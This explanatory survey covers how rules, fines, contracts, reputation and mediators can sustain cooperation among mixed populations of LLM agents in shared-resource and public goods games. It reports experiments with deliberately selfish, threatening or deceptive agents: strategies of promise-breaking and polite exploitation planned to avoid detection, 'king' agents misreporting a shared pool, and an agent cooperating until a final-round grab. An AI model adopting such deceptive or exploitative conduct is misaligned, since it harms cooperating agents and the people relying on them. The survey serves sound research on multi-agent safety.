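# Institutional design for sustaining cooperation in mixed populations of AI agents

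## What is the problem, and what counts as an institution?

AI agents with different owners and goals increasingly work in the same places, where each can gain at the others' expense. Institutional design means choosing rules, and ways of enforcing them, so that the group still does well when some members would rather take than contribute. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in human communities for decades, and research on AI agents borrows many of their games and much of their vocabulary.

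A simple case has five agents fishing one lake. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation around it called GovSim, in which a large language model (LLM) makes each fisher's decisions. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, the simulation carries out all five at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the cap. If S is the stock at the start of the month and H the total catch, then

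next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (S − H)).

The group can take 50 tons from a full lake of 100, and the stock will be back at 100 a month later, so a monthly catch of ten tons each is sustainable indefinitely. Larger catches shrink the stock, and if it falls below five tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

If one agent takes 20 tons while the other four keep to ten, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. For the lake to fill again, the group must leave 50 tons, so it can catch only 30 in the second month, or six tons each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of the 20 it would have caught by keeping to ten a month. The others catch 16 each, and the group's total is ten tons lower. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty, and each agent has 20 tons for the year instead of a possible 120.

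This is a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates. The lake is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw from and that overuse depletes. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020), which explains the terms used by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, gives two defining features of such a resource: one user's consumption leaves less for the others, and keeping users out is costly.

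The same conflict arises when agents must give and not merely refrain from taking. In a public goods game, each of N agents starts with an endowment e and pays some part of it, cᵢ, into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor α, greater than 1 but smaller than N, and shares the result equally, whoever contributed. With C for the sum of all contributions, agent i ends with

(e − cᵢ) + αC/N.

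Each token an agent contributes to the pool changes its own payoff by α/N − 1, where α is the multiplier and N is the number of agents. This is negative because α is smaller than N, so an agent does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used seven LLM agents with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Each agent ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if no one contributes. If six contribute everything and one free-rides (shares the benefit without contributing), the free-rider ends with about 47 tokens and the others with about 27 each.

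Leaving fish in the lake is a similar contribution. When the stock is below its cap, a ton left behind becomes two after a month, and an agent's one-fifth share of that is 0.4 tons. Unlike in the public goods game, though, the return keeps growing, because the fish double each month. After three months the ton has become eight and a one-fifth share is 1.6 tons, provided that the lake has not filled up and nobody else has caught the fish first. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore has some reason to hold back, but only if it expects the others to hold back too.

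That condition points to a second motive for overfishing. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) separates greed, where exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, from fear, where being the only cooperator gives a lower payoff than defecting along with everyone else. The prisoner's dilemma contains both. Chicken, which has only greed, and the Stag Hunt, which has only fear, also count as social dilemmas in the wider technical sense. The difference matters when designing a remedy, because credible assurance that others will cooperate may be enough for a fearful agent but will do little for a greedy one.

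### From the 2024 results to the present

The first LLM agents tested on a shared fishing lake usually emptied it. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the fishery, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4-turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (6.7%). The other models never kept it alive for 12 months, and several, including both sizes of Llama 3, used it up in the first month.

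Much of this looks more like poor planning than selfishness. When the experimenters asked models to choose a catch outside any group, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long the resource survived. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most that everyone could take without shrinking the stock lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues presented the sentence as moral reasoning ("what if everybody did that?"). But when Silverio et al. (2026) repeated the experiment with newer small models in *Reproducibility Study*, most of the benefit came from the number rather than the moral principle.

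Newer models need less of this help. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), groups of four cooperative agents running GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini kept the resource going in every run, with no excessive catches. A harsher version of the lake is still difficult. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), every agent had to obtain seven units of fish a round or leave the game for good. Total demand was 35 units against a sustainable yield of 50, so there was enough for everyone. Yet across eight mostly small and mid-sized models, 72.5% of the runs without any law-making lasted 12 rounds, and 52.5% did so with nobody starving. Still, the plain lake is no longer a hard problem for capable models when all the fishers mean well, and the harder question is what happens when some do not.

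### How agents come to be uncooperative

A mixed population is a group whose agents differ in goals, training, capability or willingness to cooperate. The standard GovSim group is not mixed, since all five agents run on the same model with the same instructions. To study a mixed population, experimenters have to introduce the differences themselves, and they have done so in several ways that are easy to conflate as "less aligned".

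The simplest way to make an agent selfish is to tell it to be. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the established agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, which suggests that an agent with selfish instructions may still respond to its neighbours.

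Some studies go further and prompt agents to be hostile. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) wrote three such prompts for *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit order to turn the group's enforcement system against rivals. Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave one agent in four a detailed plan for one of six behaviours, including threats, greedy exploitation hidden behind polite language, and panic buying, in which the agent defects early because it fears that others will.

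Fine-tuning can also produce agents that misbehave without being told to. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned one group of models on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and a comparison group on good advice and secure code. The first group broke the rules of the simulated environments substantially more often, despite instructions to follow them, but less often than the agents with hostile prompts. Of the laboratory versions, this is probably the closest to a model whose training has gone wrong without its owner noticing.

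Some uncooperative agents are fixed programs. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980 pitted hand-written strategies against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program that always defects remains a useful worst case because no threat or reward will change its next move. Other agents, like most of the 2024 fishers, are too weak to plan and do the same damage unintentionally.

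These categories leave out at least one case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents the rules of the public goods game without suggesting a goal. Four conventional models produced no free-riders, defined as agents that gave a quarter of their tokens or less. With OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, 69% of the choices were free-riding. Nobody had instructed it to be selfish, and weak planning is not an obvious explanation.

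The cause matters because each kind of agent calls for a different response. A poor planner needs to know the sustainable catch. A fine will deter a selfish agent that can calculate, but a program that always defects will pay the fine and keep defecting until it runs out of money or somebody removes it.

### The three parts of an institution

An institution is a set of rules about who may do what, together with a way of observing behaviour and attaching consequences to it. Ostrom's definition was broader, covering almost any prescription that people use to organise their repeated dealings. The narrower sense is close to what she and Sue Crawford called the grammar of institutions. As McGinnis summarises it, a full rule names the actors it covers, an action, whether they must, may or must not take it, the conditions, and an "or else" that makes somebody responsible for punishing breaches.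 A statement without the "or else" is a norm rather than a rule.

A rule for the lake might be that no agent may take more than ten tons in a month, or else the lake's manager will bar it from fishing the next month. The rule works only if somebody can see the catches. The original GovSim publishes every catch, and its agents often agree on a limit when they talk, so it already has observation and something like a norm. But it has no penalty, so an agent that ignores the limit faces only complaints. Norms did have some effect, since overuse rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations.

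Punishing free-riders also uses up the punisher's own resources. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, an agent could spend one token to take three away from another. Everyone benefits if free-riders start to contribute, but only the punisher gives up tokens. An agent can therefore contribute its full share to the pool and still leave the punishing to others. Game theorists call such an agent a second-order free-rider.

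Institutions are one of two broad ways to make a group more cooperative. The other is to change the agents, by prompting them to be considerate or fine-tuning them on moral choices. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CoopEval* that changing the agents depends on every user and model provider choosing to do it. We cannot assume they all will in a mixed population. *CoopEval* instead leaves the agents as they are and changes the game they play.

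The prisoner's dilemma from their experiments shows how this can work. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns one unit more whatever the other player does, and in single plays of the four dilemmas they tested, all the modern models defected. A contract is an agreed and enforced transfer of payoff that depends on what the players do. In this game, it requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 units, so the defector's 3 becomes 1 and the cooperator's 0 becomes 2. Without changing how much either player cares about the other, the contract makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1, whatever the other player does.

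Institutions can change different parts of the game. A contract changes the payoffs, a reputation system changes what agents know about each other, and expulsion changes who may play. A mediator (a third party with a published plan) makes the moves for agents that choose to delegate to it. The line between changing the game and changing the agents can blur. The sentence about sustainable catches in GovSim changed the agents because it went into their memories, but a lake authority that posted the same number on a public board would be changing the game.

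### Testbeds and measures

Researchers study these questions in three kinds of artificial world. The first is the matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, in which a table or formula gives the payoff for every combination of choices. Matrix games are useful because researchers can work out what a rational agent would do and compare it with what the agents did. But they are poor models of real dilemmas, partly because they reduce cooperation to a single decision.

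Joel Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) to deal with this. The agents move about a simulated world for many steps, and cooperation is a behaviour they learn. Because cooperation comes in degrees, the experimenter has to set thresholds, such as how aggressive a policy can be before it counts as defection. The agents usually learn by trial and error, as in Melting Pot, a collection of such worlds. GovSim belongs to the third and newest kind, the language-based commons, where LLM agents read a description of their situation, negotiate in words and then act. Of the three kinds, this one uses agents most like those that companies now deploy, but its results date quickly, as the 2024 figures did.

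Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can track how a group is doing. They used four measures in a sequential social dilemma about gathering apples: efficiency (total reward), equality, sustainability (how late in the game rewards still arrive) and peace. Their agents could knock each other out of play for 25 steps. Late in training, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace declined, because agents that were out of play could not pick apples.

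GovSim uses a similar set of measures. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Efficiency compares the total catch with the best possible, which for the lake is 12 × 50 = 600 tons. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly a total is divided, and over-usage is the share of catches above the sustainable level. Any one of these can mislead. The larger Llama 3 model scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality in 2024 by emptying the resource in the first month and sharing it out almost evenly. Composite scores can mislead too. On the "system health" index of Kulshreshtha and colleagues, a group running Mistral-7B that collapsed after one month still scored 64 out of 100. Rehm's measure of survival without starvation can also mislead because, where the agents can make laws, it includes runs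 in which the group expelled some of its members.

In a mixed population, the best measure is often the welfare of the cooperative agents, which group totals can hide. Suppose one fisher takes 26 tons every month and the other four take six each to save the lake. The lake survives the year at 100% efficiency, but the four end up with 72 tons each instead of the 120 they would have had with equal shares. Equality drops to 68 out of 100 and one catch in five counts as over-usage, but neither figure measures how well the cooperative agents did. Ye and Steinhardt come closer to measuring this by counting separately how many rule-abiding and rule-breaking agents an enforcement system removes, since a system that removes both at the same rate doesn't protect the rule-abiding ones.

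## How fast can a few uncooperative agents ruin a shared resource?

The sustainable harvest each month is half the stock at the start of that month. If four agents each take a fifth of that harvest and a fifth agent takes 30 tons regardless of the stock, the lake can be empty in three months.

| Month | Stock at the start | Catch of the four | Catch of the greedy agent | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
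| 1 | 100 | 10 each | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 each | 30 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | about 1 each | whatever remains | 0 |

The four do reduce their catches as the stock falls, but their rule assumes that the fifth agent is doing the same.

The stock collapses quickly because the monthly doubling that replenishes the lake also doubles any shortfall. If the stock is D tons below 100 and the group's total catch exceeds 50 tons by x, next month's shortfall is 2(D + x). If the group starts with a full lake and exceeds 50 tons by x every month, the shortfall grows from 2x to 6x, 14x and 30x. Even one extra ton a month empties the lake in the sixth month, so a small arithmetic error can do the same damage as greed, though it takes longer.

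Some shared resources recover after being used up, whereas an empty lake stays empty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents sharing a fixed pool of credits for an online service, which resets every day. If the agents use up the credits early, they lose access for the rest of the day.

The four could save the lake by taking five tons each in the first month. The total catch would then be 50, and the stock would return to 100. If they kept this up for a year, each would catch 60 tons, far more than the roughly 17 it gets if the lake collapses. But the greedy agent would catch 360 tons, three times what it would have caught by cooperating. If the four did not limit their catch this way, it would get at most 72. The greedy agent therefore gains from its greed only if the others hold back, and they have good reason to do so.

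They would also have to act before they had any evidence, because nobody sees the first month's catches until the month is over. If they wait a month, the stock is down to 60 tons. The greedy agent's 30 tons are then the entire sustainable harvest, so the other four can hold the lake steady only by catching nothing. Two greedy agents would together take 60 tons a month and empty the lake in the third month, even if the others caught nothing.

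### When agents can talk but not enforce

Conversation can be enough to stop overfishing when the overfishing is a mistake. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on the same GovSim lake. Groups running only GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, while groups running only DeepSeek-V3 sustained it all year. When one GPT-4o-mini fisher joined four running DeepSeek-V3, the lake lasted 12 months in every run. In one exchange, another fisher proposed a limit of 10 tons after the GPT-4o-mini fisher had taken 20, and the GPT-4o-mini fisher agreed.

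This worked less well as the number of poor planners rose. With two GPT-4o-mini fishers, both cut back after the first discussion, but two of the three runs still collapsed. With three, the lake collapsed after a month. GovSim's agents fish before they first talk, so good advice can come too late. The outcome also depends on which model the other agents run. One GPT-4o-mini fisher among four running GPT-4-turbo also cut back, yet those lakes lasted only 3.7 months on average.

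An agent that means to take more is harder to persuade. The selfish newcomer that Piatti and colleagues added to established groups sometimes gave in, but the average catch per agent still fell from 66 tons to 35. In runs without the newcomer, agents that overfished usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. Only about 1% of what the agents said excused or punished anyone's behaviour.

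Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested agents that were much more committed. One agent in each group of four followed one of six strategies:

- **Greedy exploitation:** taking more than a fair share, often behind polite language.
- **Strategic deception:** making promises it plans to break.
- **Threat:** warning that it will deplete everything if the others resist.
- **Punishment:** harming agents that break a limit, even at its own expense.
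- **First-mover advantage:** taking a large share early, so that the others must accept what is left.
- **Panic buying:** overusing the resource for fear that others will do so first.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several round-by-round plans for the chosen strategy and scored them on payoff, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect. After each round, it revised the remaining steps of the best plan based on what the other agents had said and done. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of 12, that the resource lasted.

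| Model | All four cooperative | One of the four uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their results by saying that uncooperative agents made the resource collapse within one to seven rounds. That is the typical case, but a fifth of the GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative member lasted all 12 rounds. Greedy and first-mover agents caused collapse fastest, followed by agents that made threats or panic-bought, and then by deceptive agents.

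Groups with a punisher lasted longest, because a punisher cooperates until another agent breaks the limit. One punisher's plan was to take 40 units every round from then on if any agent took more than eight. The basic problem with retaliation on a lake without formal rules is that agents can only retaliate by fishing more, which hurts those who kept to the limit as much as those who broke it.

On the study's composite index of system health, a single unrevised plan left groups at about 51% of the cooperative level, while the full planning procedure left them at 16%. Because careful planning made such a large difference, the results are closer to a stress test than to an estimate of what an ordinary selfish agent would do.

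### Depletion without a defector

The weaker groups in that table ran out of resources with no defector among them, and newer models can do the same when the resource is scarce enough. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model the job of keeping their own electricity supply running. Each had a private battery and could draw on a shared reserve. After using its own power, each agent was still 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each round, or 11 kWh across the group. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or to preserve the reserve.

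The experimenters changed only how quickly the reserve renewed itself. When it could replace at least 11 kWh a round, groups running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it in good condition. When the most it could replace was 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort effectively emptied it before the 24 rounds ended. This typically happened between rounds 14 and 20, much later than the collapses that deliberate defectors caused in GovSim, though the two environments differ too much for a strict comparison.

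The agents could have avoided this by switching off flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group would preserve the reserve, and that four purely selfish agents would too if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, selfish agents would drain it, much as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but giving too little weight to the future would.

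The experiment cannot show whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renews, or understood it and failed to coordinate. Their instructions also asked them to limit cuts in their own demand, which probably encouraged them to use the reserve now rather than save it. If poor planning is the problem, more reasoning effort does not reliably fix it, because it reduced the average shortfall by over three-quarters for Gemini but gave no clear improvement for GPT or Grok.

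### Unequal power

Quizzing a model outside the game is one way to separate bad planning from bad intent. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, which chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. When the same model controlled a shared pool with no limit on what it could take, it took too much and the pool collapsed within a round or two, even though the model could evidently work out the sustainable amount.

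Borah's main experiment varied the power of one agent in a group of four. The pool held 120 dollars, and whatever remained after each round doubled, up to that cap. In the equal version, all four agents chose at the same time and could take up to 30 dollars each. A "boss" had the same 30-dollar limit but chose last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In a fourth version, the king announced the size of the pool to the others and could lie about it. Apart from that announcement, the agents could not talk to each other, and the prompts favoured neither greed nor cooperation.

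Across 11 models, the share of runs lasting all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The labels don't seem to be responsible, since two of the models hardly changed their behaviour when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters.

The limit on the boss made the pool last much longer. Across the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. With GPT-5, it lasted 12 rounds under a boss and 3.8 under a king. Kings misreported the pool in 94% of rounds, usually by understating it. This mainly made the payoffs more unequal and did not shorten the pool's life by a statistically detectable amount.

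When the king could not lie, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going in every run. GPT-4o typically took about 15 dollars a round through round 11, then about 75 in the last round, reasoning that there was no longer any future to protect. This shows why intent is hard to infer from behaviour, since a patient selfish agent can look exactly like a cooperative one for 11 rounds.

### Larger groups, and users who copy success

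We can learn little from groups of four or five agents about resources that hundreds share. To study larger groups, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies and turn them into short programs. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first, and half for one that put the agent first. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256. They could not communicate, and they received only the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round.

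A few selfish programs did not ruin every game. In the public goods game, groups using strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did reasonably well until the share of group-minded programs fell to around 40%, when welfare dropped sharply. They held up until then partly because a free-rider in this game can withhold only its own contribution. Even in the study's common-pool game, a defector could take only twice as much as a cooperator. The greedy fisher at the start of this section and Borah's kings had no such limit.

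The larger danger came from users changing their agents. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude. After every set of games, each user compared payoffs with one other user and might copy that user's choice. The probability of copying was

1 / (1 + exp(−(their payoff − own payoff))),

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is a mild pressure: a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and the most successful possible peer only 73% of the time. Even so, group size made a large difference to where the population settled.

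| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some contain only group-minded agents, which earn enough for others to copy them. If half the population is group-minded, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of being entirely group-minded. For a group of 64, the chance is practically zero.

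Group size also changes the incentive to contribute. The public goods game doubled contributions whatever the size of the group, so an agent got back half of what it gave in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. The results therefore combine the effect of fewer all-cooperative groups with the effect of a weaker private incentive to contribute.

Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 rounds of copying to show where such a population tends to settle, and they make no claim about how long that would take. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow the change. But users moved towards selfish agents because those agents earned more, without anyone having to plant a hostile agent.

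## What can game theory guarantee when some agents will not cooperate?

Users who keep switching to agents with higher payoffs will stop only when nobody can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single play, because in any other outcome at least one player could gain by switching to defection.

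Some Nash equilibria depend on empty threats. Suppose that in the last round of a public goods game, one agent threatens to spend tokens punishing free-riders. If the others believe the threat, they contribute, the agent never has to punish anyone, and nobody gains by changing plan. But if somebody did free-ride, the agent would lose tokens by punishing and gain nothing, since no rounds remain. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the agents' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it would never reach if everyone followed their plans.

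### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

Repetition makes credible threats possible. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both follow a plan called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until anyone defects and then to defect forever. As long as both keep to it, each gets 2 a round and expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

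A player that defects now gets 3, then 1 in every later round, for a total of

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains one unit now but loses one unit in every later round, so cooperation requires the players to expect at least one later round on average. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply once the other player has switched to permanent defection.

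The players must also not know which round is last. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so in the round before it nobody can threaten to withhold future cooperation, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

The folk theorem generalises this argument. In a simple version, if an outcome gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game does, the players can sustain it in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game when δ is high enough. The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones, which matters for mixed populations.

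Grim trigger suits agents that never make mistakes. If each of seven agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds, there is a 57% chance that at least one will do so within 12 rounds and end cooperation for good. Milder punishments can be enough to deter defection. Tewolde and colleagues set δ to 0.8 in their main experiments. With that value, three rounds of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma reduce a defector's expected payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 units, which is more than the one unit it gains by defecting.

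### How many permanent defectors can a group carry?

A permanent defector would set off grim trigger in the first round. The other agents could instead ignore it and go on cooperating among themselves, but this is worthwhile only if enough of them remain. Take the earlier public goods game, with N = 7 agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of α = 1.6. If k agents contribute everything and the rest nothing, each contributor ends the round with αk/N times its endowment. This beats universal defection, which leaves everyone with exactly the endowment, only if

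k > N/α = 7/1.6 = 4.375.

At least five of the seven must therefore contribute, so the group can tolerate two permanent defectors.

The five must also have no reason to quit. Suppose that each contributes only as long as the other four do. An agent that quits keeps its 20 tokens and gives up the 4.6 it would have got back from them, a gain of 15.4 however many others contribute. From the next round on, nobody contributes and everyone gets 20. The quitter then loses 12 tokens a round if all seven had been contributing, but only 2.9 if five had. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so in units of the endowment, quitting does not pay when

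δ/(1 − δ) × (αk/N − 1) ≥ 1 − α/N,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (N − α) / (α(k − 1)).

With seven contributors this is 5.4/9.6, or about 0.56. With five it is 5.4/6.4, or about 0.84.

| Agents contributing | Tokens for each contributor | Tokens for one that quits, in that round | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 27.4 | 42.9 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 38.3 | 0.84 |
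| 4 | 18.3 | 33.7 | none is high enough |

With two defectors, the other agents must therefore expect about 5.4 later rounds, rather than 1.3, to keep contributing. A δ of 0.8 would be enough to sustain cooperation among six contributors but not among five.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows which two agents will never contribute. In practice, a selfish agent could pretend to be one of them. A free-rider alongside five contributors ends each round with 42.9 tokens, nearly twice what a contributor gets, so an agreement that excuses any two free-riders gives every agent an incentive to be one of the two. There are 21 possible pairs, and excusing any one of them is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.84. Every agent prefers the equilibria in which it is excused.

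Tolerance also varies between games. It is zero in the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues used, which has a multiplier of 1.5. If one player free-rides, the two contributors get the same payoff as if nobody had contributed.

Agents that deal in pairs can avoid defectors and so may tolerate many more of them. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 self-interested traders running DeepSeek-V3. They added programs that always took goods without delivering, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. In the version where agents had only messages and a record of each other's past dealings to rely on, the average honest trader's utility fell only from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. Ng and Shen ran this version once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the market survived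 a share of defectors that would have made contributing pointless in the seven-agent game.

### One theorem for four institutions

Tewolde and colleagues extended the logic of grim trigger from repetition to mediation, contracts and higher-order reputation. Their Theorem 1 covers any one-shot game that has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers. They proved that players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator or can sign contracts. Repetition and higher-order reputation also make this possible if the continuation probability is high enough.

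With higher-order reputation, players see how a partner behaved, whom it was dealing with at the time, and how those players had behaved before. In the proof, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting when all their partners are in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. If they couldn't see whom a partner had defected against, a player that had punished a defector would look like a defector itself. For simpler records, Tewolde and colleagues proved only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, in which threats to punish defection need not be credible.

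The proofs assume that every player is rational, and a single irrational player can undo the result. The mediator cooperates on its users' behalf only if everyone delegates to it, and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts. A designer could relax these conditions, for example by having the mediator in the seven-agent game cooperate whenever five agents delegate. But then, as before, two agents would do better by staying out.

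Theorem 1 shows that cooperation is possible, but it does not guarantee that agents will reach it, even when all of them are rational. Universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four institutions, because an agent that expects the others to defect whatever happens, and to reject any contract, can do no better than defect too.

A third party with money can sometimes help agents settle on the better equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a result by Monderer and Tennenholtz for any one-shot game and any Nash equilibrium in which players do not randomise. The third party can promise payments that make each player's equilibrium strategy its best choice whatever the others do, and it pays nothing if they all follow those strategies. In a Stag Hunt, where agents defect only because they fear others will, it could promise to compensate anyone who cooperates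 alone. It would never have to pay if all the agents were rational, but if one always defected, it would have to pay each time they played.

### Rules that withstand faulty and hostile agents

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes mechanism design as game theory run in reverse. The designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested agents with private information will bring it about. Rules are incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting its information truthfully or, more loosely, by doing what the designer intends. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so the bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it.

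Some goals are incompatible even when every agent is rational. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have private valuations, no mechanism can simultaneously guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, that neither loses by taking part, and that no outsider has to put in money.

Truthful bidding in the auction is best whatever the other bidders do, so it remains best even if some of them are faulty or malicious. A Nash equilibrium doesn't give this protection, because each player's strategy only has to be best when all the others follow theirs. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) notes that one irrational participant can be enough to break the equilibrium.

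In a 2002 paper on fault-tolerant implementation, Kfir Eliaz allowed for a limited number of faulty players who might do anything. He required every other player's plan to be a best reply whatever the faulty players did.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern went further in 2006 with the (k,t)-robust equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, even with the help of up to t players who behave arbitrarily. Those t players also cannot make the others worse off, a property known as t-immunity. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) notes that Eliaz did not require immunity. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0.

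In the seven-agent public goods game, grim trigger fails both tests. If a faulty agent is going to set off the trigger anyway, the others would do better not to contribute from the start. The faulty agent's defection also cuts their payoff from 32 tokens a round to 20. Excusing two free-riders does not solve the problem, because whenever the faulty agents happen to contribute, a selfish agent can free-ride in their place.

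Individual fines work better. An agent gains about 0.77 tokens by withholding a token, so a fine of 0.8 for each token withheld makes contributing the best choice whatever anyone else does. This meets Eliaz's requirement for any number of faulty agents. It does not provide immunity, because an agent that withholds all 20 tokens still reduces the payoff of each of the other six by about 4.6 tokens. If each defector instead pays the other six agents that amount each, a total of 27.4 tokens, contributors end with 32 tokens however many agents defect, and each defector ends with 20.

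Large groups have some immunity to faulty players even without transfers. Gradwohl and Reingold's *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) showed that in large games an honest player's equilibrium payoff hardly changes as long as the number of faulty players stays below a threshold. In a public goods game with 700 agents and the same multiplier, one free-rider lowers each other player's payoff by only about 0.05 tokens. Grim trigger would remove this advantage, because it makes everyone defect after one agent does.

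Someone has to impose fines, and a mediator only works if everyone trusts it. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* describes how agents can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages that reproduce what it would have done. Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern showed that this method can resist coalitions of up to k players if there are more than 3k players in total and the others can punish deviation. For example, seven agents could resist a coalition of two if the other five can punish it.

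### The case that rules are not enough

Fines and compensation require somebody to verify who did what. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that such verification is often impossible, so good rules must be combined with prosocial agents, which give weight to other agents' payoffs as well as their own. In one example, two firms' AI agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it cannot enforce hard work if nobody can verify effort.

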